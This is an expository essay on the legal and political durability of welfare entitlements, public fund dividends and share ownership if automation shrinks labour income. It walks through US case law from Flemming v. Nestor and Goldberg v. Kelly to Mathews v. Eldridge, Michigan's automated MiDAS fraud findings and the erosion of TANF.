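# Legal Durability of Welfare Entitlements, Public Dividends and Property Rights under Automation

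## Legal claims to income and the ways they can be lost

A legal claim to income is a right to receive money without doing paid work at the time. Pensions, welfare benefits, dividends from public funds and returns on property are all claims of this kind. Most working-age households live mainly on wages and treat such claims as a supplement or a safety net. If machines came to do most paid work, these claims would have to support most people for most of their lives and keep their value from one decade to the next. A claim's durability is how well it holds its real value over decades, given who can change it, by what procedure, and what they would have to give up to do so.

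### One income in four legal forms

A promise to pay an American household $10,000 a year could take any of four legal forms, and the household might not notice the difference until someone tried to change the promise.

A statutory entitlement is a benefit that federal law requires the government to pay to everyone who meets stated conditions, such as age, disability or low income. Congress can change the amount or the conditions by passing another law, which takes a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or two thirds of both houses to override a veto. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, but a budget procedure called reconciliation lets a simple majority change many benefit programmes. A household that received less than the law provides would normally appeal within the agency and then sue in a federal district court. The court can order the agency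 to pay what current law provides, but it will rarely stop Congress from reducing future benefits.

A constitutional right binds the legislature as well. The US federal constitution contains no right to an income, so this household would need an amendment. By the usual route, two thirds of both houses of Congress propose one (290 representatives and 67 senators, if all of them vote) and 38 of the 50 states ratify it. Removing the right later would take the same votes. Making a rule harder to change than ordinary law is called entrenchment. The government would still owe the money, but the household could ask the federal courts, and ultimately the Supreme Court, to strike down a law that cut the payment. Much would depend on the wording, because judges could enforce a stated amount more easily than a right to an "adequate" income, where they would have to decide what is adequate or defer to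 the legislature. Even if the household won, Congress would still have to provide the funds, because judges cannot appropriate money.

Households that receive a dividend from a public fund do not own a share of the fund that they could sell or leave to their children, although the payment resembles income from property. The state owns the financial assets in a sovereign wealth fund and pays residents part of the return, as Alaska has done since 1982. A household's claim depends on the dividend law. The state legislature can typically change that law, or vote a smaller payment, by simple majority, subject to the governor's veto. Complaints go to the state courts. A constitution may protect the fund's capital but not the dividend, in which case the payments can end while the fund continues.

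Shares are property, so the household can enforce its ownership against other people, and the state may not take the shares without legal justification and, usually, payment. But the household is not owed $10,000 in dividends, because the company's directors decide by majority vote whether to pay one, and until they declare it there is no debt to enforce. A shareholder who suspects the directors of abusing their position sues in the courts of the state where the company is incorporated, which for many large American companies means the Delaware Court of Chancery. If the federal government took the shares, the household could demand compensation, in the Court of Federal Claims for any sum above $10,000. Shares are also the hardest of the four forms to acquire. At a payout of 4% a year, $10,000 requires $250,000 of stock, while the median American household has total wealth of $215,000, according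 to the Federal Reserve survey figures in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

### Three kinds of legal protection

Lawyers' standard way to describe how strongly a claim is protected comes from *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972), which distinguishes three rules for acquiring another person's claim. Under a property rule, the taker must buy the claim at a price the holder accepts, so the holder can refuse. Under a liability rule, the taker may acquire the claim without consent after paying a value that a court or another public body sets. Under a rule of inalienability, the holder may not sell the claim, even willingly. The paper uses "entitlement" for any interest that the law favours, a much wider sense than a welfare benefit.

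One asset can fall under all three rules. In their example, a man named Taney owns a house. Under a property rule, a neighbour who wants the house must pay Taney's price. Under a liability rule, the government can take it by eminent domain (compulsory purchase) and pay an official valuation. Under a rule of inalienability, the law will not recognise a sale if Taney is drunk or mentally incompetent.

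Calabresi and Melamed gave a reason for using a liability rule instead of giving owners a veto. In their example, a thousand people each own a plot that they value at $8,000, or $8 million in total. A neighbouring town of 100,000 people would pay $100 each, or $10 million, to turn the land into a park. Everyone could gain from the sale. But if enough owners hold out for more than $10,000, hoping to capture the surplus, the price passes $10 million and the town gets no park. Compulsory purchase prevents such hold-outs, but the owner bears the risk of a low valuation. If an owner named Taney truly values his plot at $12,000 but his neighbours sold identical plots for $10,000, he will probably get only the market price.

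Bans on sale have several possible justifications. A sale may harm third parties, including people who are distressed to see others become destitute. People may want to bind themselves against later temptation. Or lawmakers may think they know better than the seller. Calabresi and Melamed cautioned that such bans also make some groups richer and others poorer, and that this may be the real motive behind a protective argument. Their caution applies to any plan to hand out shares that nobody may sell.

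A property rule protects the household's shares against private buyers, and a liability rule protects them against the state. The household's statutory benefit doesn't fit this scheme as well. American law bars retirees from selling or pledging future Social Security payments, but if Congress cuts those payments, retirees generally can neither block the cut nor demand compensation. None of the three rules describes this position exactly, though one could call it a liability rule with compensation set at zero.

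### How a claim is lost

Outright abolition is only one of the ways in which the $10,000 can disappear.

- The legislature repeals the law behind the payment. An ordinary majority can do this to a statutory benefit, and usually to a fund dividend.
- The legislature keeps the law and fails to appropriate the money. An appropriation is an act, usually annual, that authorises officials to spend public funds. Some benefits have a permanent appropriation, so payment continues until Congress acts. Where a payment needs a fresh vote each year, inaction is enough to stop it.
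- Lawmakers or officials add conditions, such as hours of work, a means test or a longer period of residence. The $10,000 stays in the statute and fewer households receive it.
- Inflation or growth erodes the amount. At 3% inflation, a fixed $10,000 will buy after 24 years what about $4,900 buys today. Linking the payment to prices solves that problem but not the problem of growth. If average income starts at $50,000 and grows by 10% a year in real terms, a payment that only keeps up with prices falls from 20% of average income to 3% in two decades.
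- The government taxes the income. A 30% tax on dividends leaves the shareholder $7,000, and nobody has taken a single share.
- The state, or some other power, seizes the asset. The target may be private shares, or the public fund that pays the dividend.
- The holder sells the claim, or pledges it for a loan and defaults. Of the four forms only the shares are alienable, meaning that the holder can sell, pledge or give them away.
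- The administration fails. An office loses records, demands documents that the household cannot produce, or pays the wrong account. The legal right is intact and the money does not arrive.

Shares also carry the risk that the company may do badly, which no legal rule removes. Swapping its benefit for stock makes a household less vulnerable to an ordinary vote in Congress but more vulnerable to the market and its own bad decisions.

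### What courts enforce and what governments keep

A claim can survive these threats through legal or political durability. Legal durability is the extent to which a court will enforce the claim against people who want to cut the payment. Political durability is the willingness of those in power to keep paying, whether or not a court could make them.

Legal and political protection do not always go together. Social Security has paid monthly benefits since 1940 under a statute that Congress is free to amend, largely because current and future pensioners are a large electorate. A constitutional right gives little protection where the government ignores judgments or has filled the courts with its own supporters. Legal protection can still help opponents of a cut politically. If the cut requires a US constitutional amendment, 38 states must ratify it, which gives opponents time to organise and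 many places to block it.

Ownership also depends on political support. Calabresi and Melamed illustrate this with a cabbage patch. If Taney owns the patch and Marshall, who is bigger, wants a cabbage, Marshall will take it unless the state intervenes. If the cabbages are communal and Marshall has grown them and refuses to share, Taney again needs the state to get any. Similarly, a shareholder needs the government to prevent interference with their shares, and a recipient of a dividend from common wealth needs it to keep paying, so both depend on its willingness to act for the weaker party.

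### Why automation raises the question

Wages spread income widely because almost everyone can sell their labour at some point in life. Ownership of capital (machines, buildings, software, companies) is far more concentrated. The distribution of income therefore depends heavily on the labour share, the part of national income paid for work.

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel, argues that advanced automation would drive labour's share of income towards zero. They reason that workers and machines have so far needed each other. A third hammer, for example, adds little when a worker has two hands. If doubling the stock of machines cuts the return on each machine by more than half, the owners together earn less than before, while wages rise because each worker has more equipment. Accumulation by the rich has thus tended to correct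 itself. If machines could operate without workers, an extra machine would stay useful however many others existed, so returns would no longer fall in the same way and the owners' share of income would approach the whole.

The conclusion is conditional on full automation, which the essay defines as a state in which machines could feasibly produce every good and service, or a close substitute, and capital is abundant. People might still work, perhaps at high wages. The essay makes no claim about when this will happen. It also assumes that owners would keep their property, a premise thezvi disputes in *Dos Capital*.

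If the premises hold, the current distribution of wealth is a rough guide to the future distribution of income. Trammell and Patel give US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Company shares would probably gain more from automation than ordinary houses, and they are more concentrated than wealth overall. The richest 1% of households hold 54% of publicly traded stock, and the poorest half hold 1%. In 2022, 42% of Americans held none.

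The labour share is already falling, though this is weak evidence for the larger argument. The official American measure fell to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, after decades between 60% and 65%, according to a speech by Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr reported in Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). Another measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, fell to 49.6% in the third quarter, which put 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). But Barr also said that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far, and he listed weaker bargaining power and the dominance of fewer companies as possible causes alongside technology. The share began to slip in 2001, and part of the fall comes from changes in how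 statisticians divide income between labour and capital, as EconoTimes noted.

Trammell has since questioned the premise of full automation, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Some goods are "human-intrinsic": part of what people pay for at a concert is the human performer. Even a mild taste for such goods could keep the labour share high. Trammell's illustration gives a consumer the satisfaction

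u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human work. Machines can provide ten times as much satisfaction as people can. But the value of one more machine-made good, 10e^(−K), collapses as such goods multiply, and in a competitive market prices follow that value. With L fixed at 1, labour receives about 12% of spending when K is 2, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10.

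Trammell still expects the labour share to approach zero. People might instead spend their money on land and other scarce things, or on weapons and lawsuits, where the aim is to have more than a rival. An evening at a human concert also takes time that could go to a far better machine-made experience. If human performance did keep its value, most of the income might go to a few stars. Most households would then need another source of income even though the labour share had held up, so the question of durable claims depends somewhat less on the premise of full automation than it first appears.

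Automation would also make it harder to recover from losing a claim. Today, a worker who loses a benefit or squanders an inheritance can try to earn the money back. Trammell and Patel argue that under full automation, neither a family that spends its capital nor its heirs could expect to recover. They suggest that governments might have to limit how fast people may run down their assets, which would be a milder form of inalienability rule.

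Governments would also find it harder to fund benefits. They now pay for them largely out of taxes on wages, and would have to tax capital instead, which moves abroad more easily than workers do. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal holdings in two countries who puts all new investment into one after the other raises its tax. At a 5% return, the low-tax country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after about a decade. At a 100% return, which they think a fully automated economy might make possible, this would take no more than a year. A statutory benefit or a constitutional guarantee would depend on the government collecting the tax on capital every year.

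## Welfare benefits as "new property": the right to a hearing

A household that lives on a statutory benefit depends on Congress and on the officials who decide whether the household still qualifies. Until about 1970, American courts often treated such a benefit as a "privilege" or a gift, which officials could withdraw without a hearing. The Yale law professor Charles Reich argued that benefits should be as secure as property. The Supreme Court accepted part of his argument. It gave recipients procedural rights, such as the right to know why a payment will stop and to respond before it does, but left legislatures free to change the benefit.

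### Reich's argument

Reich (1964), in *The New Property*, began with the scale of government largess, his term for pensions and welfare as well as public jobs, contracts, subsidies, franchises and occupational licences. In 1961 American governments at all levels spent about $165 billion, when total personal income was $416 billion. Some largess never appeared in a budget. New York City charged cab drivers $200 a year for a taxi medallion, the permit to run a cab, but it had issued no new transferable ones since 1937, so the old ones sold for more than $20,000.

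Largess often replaced private wealth instead of adding to it. A worker who paid Social Security tax had less money to save, and so reached old age more dependent on the government. Officials could use that dependence to control people. New York suspended a doctor's licence over a conviction for contempt of Congress, which was unrelated to medicine. Welfare investigators woke a mother and her two children at three in the morning to look for an absent father. She had a constitutional right against unreasonable searches, but a family that insists on its rights may lose its income. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court let the government stop the old-age benefits of a man deported for past membership of the Communist Party. Reich called this system a new feudalism, in which people hold their wealth on condition that they meet obligations to the state.

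In Reich's account, property prevents this by shifting the burden of proof to the state, which must justify interfering with what a person owns. Someone who asks the state for a favour has to justify the request themselves. Reich thought that free speech and other civil liberties depended on this protection, because few people will defy an authority that controls their livelihood.

Reich rejected the argument that the state may set the terms of benefits because it provides them, pointing out that land also came from the state. American land titles go back to grants from kings and from Congress, often with conditions attached, and the law made ownership secure because security was useful to society. His comparison shows that a benefit can be property, but not that it should be. A government has to find the money for a pension every month, whereas it gives away a plot of land only once.

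Hearings were only one of Reich's proposals. He also wanted to forbid the government from making benefits conditional on giving up constitutional rights, and to limit other conditions to those relevant to a programme's purpose. He wanted the law to treat benefits as "vested", with revocation as a last resort. If public policy required the state to take away a benefit through no fault of the holder, he thought the state should "perhaps" pay compensation. He wrote that protection was most urgently needed for unemployment compensation, public assistance and old-age insurance, because people lose their livelihoods to forces they cannot control, among which he listed technological change first. In a footnote, he reported that the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution had just called for a guaranteed income for every American, working or not, because of "cybernation", a term of the time for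 automation by computer.

### The hearing before the cut-off

Six years later the Supreme Court took up the procedural part. Twenty New York City residents had sued because officials had stopped, or were about to stop, their welfare payments without a hearing. One of them, Juan DeJesus, lost his payments for refusing counselling for drug addiction, though he said he did not use drugs. The city restored his payments the day after he filed his complaint.

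By the time the case reached the Court, the city had introduced a procedure for ending benefits. A caseworker who doubted that a recipient still qualified had to discuss it with them and then convince a supervisor. The supervisor sent the recipient a letter giving reasons, and the recipient had seven days to ask a higher official for a review and send a written statement. If the recipient lost, payments stopped at once. The recipient could then have a full hearing and, if successful, receive the missed payments. State rules required that hearing within ten working days and a decision within twelve more, but the government's lawyers conceded that officials missed these deadlines.

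Justice William Brennan, writing for a 5–3 majority in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), ruled that the state had to hold the hearing before cutting off welfare. He reasoned that recipients have nothing else to live on, so a mistaken cut-off leaves them destitute while they wait. Having to look for food also makes it harder for them to fight the decision, and back pay does not undo that harm. The state also had its own interest in paying people who qualified, which outweighed the extra expense. The hearing could be informal, but recipients had to be able to speak in person, bring a lawyer if they had one, and question hostile witnesses. An impartial official then had to decide based on the evidence and give reasons. Written statements were not enough, because many recipients could not write well and the caseworker who summarised their side had usually gathered the evidence against them.

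The due process clause protects only life, liberty and property, so the ruling depended on welfare being property. The city had not disputed that the clause applied, and Brennan addressed the question briefly, in a footnote that quoted Reich and suggested that it "may be realistic today" to think of welfare as more like property than a gratuity.

Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, thought that calling a promise of charity the recipient's property "strains credulity". He knew of no other debtor whom the law forced to keep paying a disputed claim to someone too poor to repay the money. He also predicted that the ruling would hurt the poor, because officials who could not easily remove people from the rolls would investigate longer before admitting them, leaving needy applicants without aid in the meantime. This objection applies to any secure benefit, since protecting existing recipients gives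 the government a reason to accept new ones more slowly.

### When a benefit counts as property

David Roth taught political science at a state university in Oshkosh, Wisconsin, on a one-year appointment. The university told him it would not rehire him and gave no reason. Roth, who had publicly criticised the administration, sued for a statement of reasons and a hearing. Under Wisconsin law, teachers gained tenure only after four years, and the university had complete discretion over whether to rehire anyone without it.

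Roth lost 5–3. In *Board of Regents v. Roth*, Justice Potter Stewart (1972) wrote that a person has a property interest in a benefit only if they have a "legitimate claim of entitlement" to it, and that wanting, needing or expecting it is not enough. Such claims come from an independent source such as state law, not from the Constitution. The welfare recipients in New York had one because a statute defined who qualified. Roth had no such claim to be rehired because his terms of appointment covered only the period up to 30 June 1969.

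*Roth* gave courts a workable rule but limited what Reich's idea could do. Brennan insisted on an early hearing because of recipients' desperate need, but after *Roth* the wording of the law determines whether a person gets a hearing at all. If a statute provides that the government "shall pay $10,000 a year to every adult resident", each adult resident has a property interest. If it provides that an agency "may make payments, as it sees fit", residents probably have none, even if they would starve without the money. A legislature can therefore keep the constitutional right from arising by not creating an entitlement, as Congress did when it replaced the main federal welfare programme in 1996.

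Even a statute that says "shall" may not create a property interest. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), Jessica Gonzales had a court order restraining her estranged husband, and Colorado law provided that police "shall use every reasonable means" to enforce such orders. He abducted their three daughters, she repeatedly asked the police to act, they did not, and he murdered the girls. The Supreme Court held, 7–2, that she had no property interest in enforcement. Police have traditionally had discretion over arrests, so the Court wanted a clearer sign that Colorado meant to remove it. The Court also doubted that enforcement could be property at all, since it has no ascertainable monetary value. *Constituting Security and Fairness* (Resnik 2020) places the ruling in a series in which the justices looked to statutes as the source of rights, but substituted their own judgment when a statute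 seemed to confer one. On both grounds, a fixed cash payment is much safer than police protection, and safer than a promise of services such as care or job placement.

### Whether the statute can limit the hearing

In *Arnett v. Kennedy* (1974), six of the nine justices rejected the argument that a legislature that creates a property right may also decide how officials can take it away. Wayne Kennedy, a federal employee, had lost his job after allegedly accusing a superior of attempted bribery. The statute that protected him from dismissal without good cause provided only for a written exchange beforehand, not a full hearing. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the other three justices, said that an employee who relied on the statute had to "take the bitter with the sweet". Kennedy still lost, because some of the six found the procedure adequate.

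A clear majority settled the question in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985). The board had dismissed James Loudermill, a security guard, for failing to disclose a felony conviction on his job application. It gave him no chance to explain that he had thought the offence was a misdemeanour. Ohio law allowed the board to dismiss employees like him only for cause, and the board argued that the same law defined all the procedure he was due. The Court rejected this argument because the Constitution, not state law, determines the minimum procedure for taking property, even though state law determines whether a person has property in the first place. Loudermill was therefore entitled to notice of the charge, an explanation of the evidence and an opportunity to respond before he lost his job.

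Under the two rulings, a legislature may abolish an entitlement or decline to create one, but while the entitlement exists, it may not let officials end a recipient's benefits without a fair procedure. This protection lasts as long as the entitlement does, and a government that finds hearings expensive has an incentive to make its next benefit discretionary.

### How much procedure is enough

George Eldridge began receiving Social Security disability benefits in 1968. In March 1972 the state agency that monitored his case sent him a questionnaire, and he answered that his condition had not improved. The agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, concluded that his disability had ended in May, and told him why. He disputed part of the assessment in writing. In July the Social Security Administration informed him that payments would stop after that month. He could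 ask the agency to reconsider and later have a full hearing, with back pay if he won. Instead, he sued for a hearing before his payments stopped.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the government accepted that Eldridge's benefits were property and disputed only what procedure he was due. The Court ruled against him, 6–2, and set out the test that courts still use. They weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of error under the existing procedure together with the likely value of a better one, and the government's interest, including the cost.

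Justice Lewis Powell applied the test in the Court's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces. He considered Eldridge's interest weaker than a welfare recipient's because disability benefits do not depend on financial need. A disabled worker might have other resources, and could turn to welfare if not. The risk of error was lower because the decision rested mainly on medical reports, which can convey a doctor's findings well in writing, whereas welfare decisions often depended on whether a witness was telling the truth. Eldridge could also see his file and reply to it. The Court weighed the government's expense in holding hearings and continuing to pay people who no longer qualified.

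An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the first factor. Suppose an agency decides to stop paying 1,000 households $1,500 a month each. Five hundred of them ask for a hearing, hearings take six months to arrange, and 60 households will win. If the hearings come after the cut-off, each of those 60 goes without $1,500 a month until its hearing and then gets the $9,000 back. If the hearings come first, the agency pays the other 440 households $3.96 million over the six months and may recover little of it. Sparing one household the wait therefore costs up to $66,000. That looks excessive if the household has savings and perhaps cheap if it would otherwise lose its home, but the test does not put a dollar value on either hardship.

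Resnik notes that the Court had no data to measure any of the factors in its three-factor calculation. She also cites the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw's objection that the calculation leaves out equality, including the duty to treat like cases alike. *Beyond the New Property* (Reich, 1990) called the Court's list of other resources "purely speculative", since disability payments might be all that a worker had.

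The reasoning in *Mathews* would nonetheless favour recipients in an economy with little paid work. If a public payment were most households' main income, few would have wages to fall back on, so courts would have strong grounds for treating recipients like those in *Goldberg*. There would also be fewer disputes over eligibility for a universal payment, because officials would need to establish little beyond identity, age and residence.

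### Michigan's automated fraud findings

The hearing Brennan required suits a dispute between one caseworker and one recipient. But between October 2013 and September 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud. The program compared claimants' reports with employers' records and treated discrepancies as signs of dishonesty. One method was to spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter. Someone who earned $13,000 in the first six weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned $1,000 in each of the thirteen weeks, including the seven spent on benefits.

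MiDAS then posted a questionnaire to the recipient's online account. Many recipients had stopped claiming benefits months earlier and no longer checked the account. If they did not reply within ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud with no human review. The agency demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and collected by garnishing wages and seizing tax refunds. For $2,100 in benefits, the total could reach $10,500 before interest.

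The agency's own review later found that about 34,000 of the 40,195 fraud findings made by software alone, or 85%, were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589 findings, and the error rate for those was about half as high, but still 44%.

This is an easy case under *Mathews*. The sums could ruin a household, the procedure was wrong far more often than right, and the government could have avoided most of the harm by having competent staff check the file and contact the claimant. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court held that allegations of this kind, if true, described a violation of due process. The Michigan Supreme Court went further in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), ruling 4–3 that people whose property the agency had seized could sue the state for damages under Michigan's constitution. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement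 that October, about seven years after the automated findings ended.

So the law was on the claimants' side and they still lost their money for years, partly because a right to a hearing protects only people who learn of the decision in time and know how to contest it. A software error also affects everyone in the same position at once, while appeals correct it one person at a time. An audit of a few hundred randomly chosen cases would have revealed an 85% error rate within weeks.

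Two Supreme Court rulings in 2025 changed how people can enforce such rights, though neither replaced the *Mathews* test. In *Williams v. Reed*, Alabama workers sued over long delays in deciding their unemployment claims. The state's courts dismissed the case because the workers had not completed the administrative process they were challenging as too slow. The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that Alabama could not block their federal claims in this way. The Court limited enforcement in *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic*, ruling 6–3 that a Medicaid patient could not use the main federal civil rights statute to enforce a provision guaranteeing a free choice of qualified providers. It also indicated that laws setting conditions on federal grants to states will rarely create rights that individuals can enforce through that statute. A recipient may therefore have a constitutional right to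 a fair hearing but be unable to enforce some of the programme's terms against a state in federal court.

### Whether *Goldberg* went too far or not far enough

*Brennan's Best or the Court's Worst?*, a Law & Liberty essay for the ruling's fiftieth anniversary, argues that Brennan erased a necessary distinction between welfare and property. If welfare is property, reducing it should count as a taking, as seizing part of a private pension would, and legislatures could never cut it. If legislatures may cut it and it is still property, then ordinary property must be less secure than people supposed. The essay also objects that judges have no expertise in running welfare offices. It says Brennan had no evidence that holding the hearing before benefits end would make decisions much more accurate, and suggests that spot checks, with bonuses for caseworkers who decide correctly, might work better.

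The dilemma is real in principle, but courts have avoided it by giving "property" a narrower effect in this setting. After *Roth*, recipients own only the benefits that current law provides, so they can demand a hearing on whether they qualify but cannot object when the law changes those benefits. This has not weakened old property. The argument about expertise is stronger, and the Michigan case partly supports it, since checking a sample would have exposed the failure sooner than individual hearings did. But somebody has to make an agency run the checks and act on the results, and in Michigan claimants obtained damages only by going to court.

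*A New New Property* (Super, 2013) argues that procedural rights have been largely ineffective, especially for people on low incomes, and that Reich's main aim of making benefits as secure as land remains unmet. Reich had reached a similar conclusion by 1990. He thought that hearings had drawn attention to the cost of procedure and away from whether people could survive, and he now read the due process clause as guaranteeing minimum subsistence, housing and health insurance. He acknowledged that this contradicted the Supreme Court's long-standing view that the clause imposes no duty to provide anything. To defend his reading, he imagined a corporation that was the only employer and the only supplier of goods, with no land left for anyone else to farm. If the corporation excluded part of the population, he argued, the state that permitted the monopoly would have deprived those people of life,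 liberty and property.

The hearing right is more useful than the word "ineffectual" suggests. NCLEJ (2010), the legal centre that argued *Goldberg*, points out that many public programmes and their statutes have incorporated the rule. A wrongly accused recipient who attends a hearing has a chance that did not reliably exist in 1964. But the right mainly addresses errors in applying the law, while most ways of losing an income involve changes in the law or in the value of the money.

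Peñalver (2014), in *Property, Power, and Freedom*, traces part of the disappointment to Reich's choice of argument. Reich borrowed the laissez-faire idea that property protects its owner against the state, which is awkward for welfare because the taxpayers who fund it can claim the same protection. Peñalver contrasts this idea with an older tradition, represented by Thomas Paine, who in 1795 proposed paying every person £15 at the age of 21 out of a tax on estates. Paine presented the money as compensation for a natural inheritance that private landownership had taken away, so the recipients' claim arose from property and did not depend on the state's generosity.

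Super's *A New New Property* goes beyond hearings and proposes that courts treat subsistence benefits as property under the Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay compensation when it takes property. If Congress cut a benefit by $1,000 a year and owed full compensation, it would have to pay back $1,000 a year and would save nothing. Courts would in effect freeze the benefit at its current level, however tax revenue changed. Legislatures that foresaw this could promise less in the first place, as Black expected welfare offices to do in response to hearings.

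## Welfare benefits and the legislature's power to cut or repeal them

Super's proposal would reverse the rule that Congress may cut a benefit without compensating anyone. The Supreme Court laid down this rule in 1960 in a case about Social Security, the benefit that most resembles something its recipients have bought, and American courts have followed it since. A hearing cannot help people who lose money when Congress cuts a benefit, because nobody disputes the facts of their cases.

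### The deported pensioner

Ephram Nestor came to the United States from Bulgaria in 1913. Between December 1936 and January 1955, he and his employers paid Social Security tax on wages totalling $10,936.95, according to *Flemming v. Nestor* (2008), a history of the case. In November 1955 he qualified for a pension of $55.60 a month. In July 1956 the government deported him for having belonged to the Communist Party from 1933 to 1939, when membership was legal and not a ground for deportation. He lost his pension under a September 1954 law that ended benefits for people deported for this reason. His wife stayed in the United States and kept her own benefit of $27.80 a month.

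In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed, 5–4, a district court's ruling that the law had taken an "accrued property right" from Nestor. Justice John Marshall Harlan compared Social Security with a private annuity, whose holder has a contract and a claim based on the premiums paid. A Social Security pension depends on the worker's earnings record, not on the tax paid, and Congress has to run the programme indefinitely on economic forecasts that will turn out partly wrong. Congress had therefore kept the right, in section 1104 of the original 1935 Act, to "alter, amend, or repeal any provision". Harlan thought that accrued property rights would deprive the system of the "flexibility and boldness" it needed.

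Harlan left one limit on Congress's power to cut benefits: the due process clause, which protects workers against arbitrary action. Under that clause, a court may strike down a cut only if the law draws "a patently arbitrary classification, utterly lacking in rational justification". Nestor's cut-off passed this test because pensioners who live abroad do not spend their benefits in the American economy. Harlan thought it irrelevant whether Congress had actually considered this reason.

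Justice Hugo Black replied that people who pay for insurance expect insurance, not flexibility and boldness, and that no court would let a private insurer repudiate its policies in this way. He accepted that Congress could close the programme to newcomers and stop adding to what it owed existing contributors, but not that it could cancel what they had already earned. Ten years later, in *Goldberg*, Black ridiculed the idea that welfare was property, so his earlier position depended on the contributions people had paid.

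Justice William Douglas called the law a bill of attainder, a legislative act that punishes people without a trial. He asked whether Congress could also confiscate a deported man's house and savings. Justice William Brennan noted that the law ended benefits for people deported on 14 of the 18 possible grounds, and that the other four included becoming a public charge, which involved no wrongdoing. Congress had also rejected a proposal to restrict payments abroad more generally. Brennan concluded that Congress was punishing conduct it disliked.

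Brennan's account fits the facts better, since Harlan's argument about spending applied equally to American citizens who retired abroad, and Congress went on paying them. But courts will rarely strike down a law passed for a bad reason if the test accepts any conceivable reason. The test gives some protection when a law singles out an unpopular group. In 1973 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that denied food stamps to households containing unrelated people, which Congress had adopted partly to exclude "hippies". The test gives much less protection against a general cut. If Congress reduced every pension by 20% to save money, it would not be singling anyone out, and saving money is a rational purpose.

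### Three attempts to get round the rule

In *Goldberg*, the Court had compared welfare to property, which gave recipients a new argument against cuts. Raymond Belcher had broken his neck at work in West Virginia in 1968, and he and his family received $329.70 a month in federal disability benefits. The government cut this to $225.30 because he also received $203.60 in state workers' compensation, and a 1965 law capped the combined amount at 80% of a worker's former earnings. In *Richardson v. Belcher* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the cut, 4–3. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that *Goldberg* concerned procedure and its comparison with property "cannot be stretched" to restrict what Congress may change. In dissent, Douglas pointed out that Congress had left alone disabled workers with private insurance or veterans' benefits, although each of those groups was about ten times as large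 as Belcher's. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that the Court was judging the income of a disabled worker's family by the lenient test it used for business regulation.

Recipients next argued that they should at least get proper notice of a cut. In 1981 Congress reduced the share of earnings that households could deduct when they applied for food stamps from 20% to 18%, so officials counted $20 more of a $1,000 monthly income. Massachusetts sent over 16,000 households a form letter saying that their benefits would go down or stop, without saying which. Two lower courts found the letter inadequate, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed them 7–2 in *Atkins v. Parker* (1985). Justice John Paul Stevens agreed that food stamps were property, but he held that recipients owned only the entitlement as it stood and had no right to the same level the next year. They had "no greater right" to advance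 notice of the change than other voters. The vote in Congress was the process for the cut itself, though a household could still have a hearing if it thought that officials had miscalculated its benefit.

In 1951 California enrolled its public employees in Social Security under a written agreement that let the state withdraw on two years' notice. By 1983 it had given notice for 71 local bodies with about 34,000 employees, but Congress, short of money for the programme, abolished the right to withdraw. In *Bowen v. Public Agencies Opposed to Social Security Entrapment* (1986), reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 87-10c*, a unanimous Court ruled that California had lost no property. The withdrawal clause copied the statute, which Congress had reserved the right to amend, and California had paid nothing extra for that right. The Court distinguished the clause from government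 bonds and insurance policies sold for a premium, which Congress may not repudiate simply to save money.

Some members of Congress have proposed giving each retiree a certificate guaranteeing a stated monthly pension for life. In *Social Security Reform*, a legal analysis for Congress's research service, Lanza and Nicola (2014) concluded that the courts would probably let a later Congress cancel the guarantee, because retirees would have given nothing in exchange for it and one Congress cannot bind the next. Even emphatic wording may not protect a benefit. In 1937 the Supreme Court let a state cut a retired teacher's pension from $1,500 a year to $500, although the statute had promised the larger sum "annually and for life". Recipients own the money once the government has paid it.

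The durability of a statutory benefit must therefore depend on something other than the courts. American programmes with much the same legal standing have fared very differently.

### The end of the entitlement to family welfare

Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), which began in 1935, entitled poor families who met its conditions to monthly cash. States set the amounts, and the federal government paid a share of whatever they spent. In August 1996 Congress replaced AFDC with Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), a block grant that gives states a fixed sum to spend on a range of purposes. Under the statute (U.S. Code, 2023), TANF does not "entitle any individual or family to assistance". Under *Roth*, a family therefore has no property interest in TANF unless its state's law creates one.

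The main TANF grant is $16.4 billion a year, based on federal spending in the early and mid-1990s. Congress has never adjusted it for inflation, and its purchasing power has fallen by half, according to the Congressional Research Service's *PRWORA at 30* (2026). That reduction required no vote in Congress. The number of families receiving aid fell from a peak of 5.1 million in March 1994 to under 924,000 in December 2025. Some mothers left because they found jobs, but aid also reaches a much smaller share of poor families. For every 100 families in poverty, 68 received cash in 1996 and 21 in 2023, according to *Congress, States Have Eroded TANF Programs for 30 Years*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank critical of the 1996 law.

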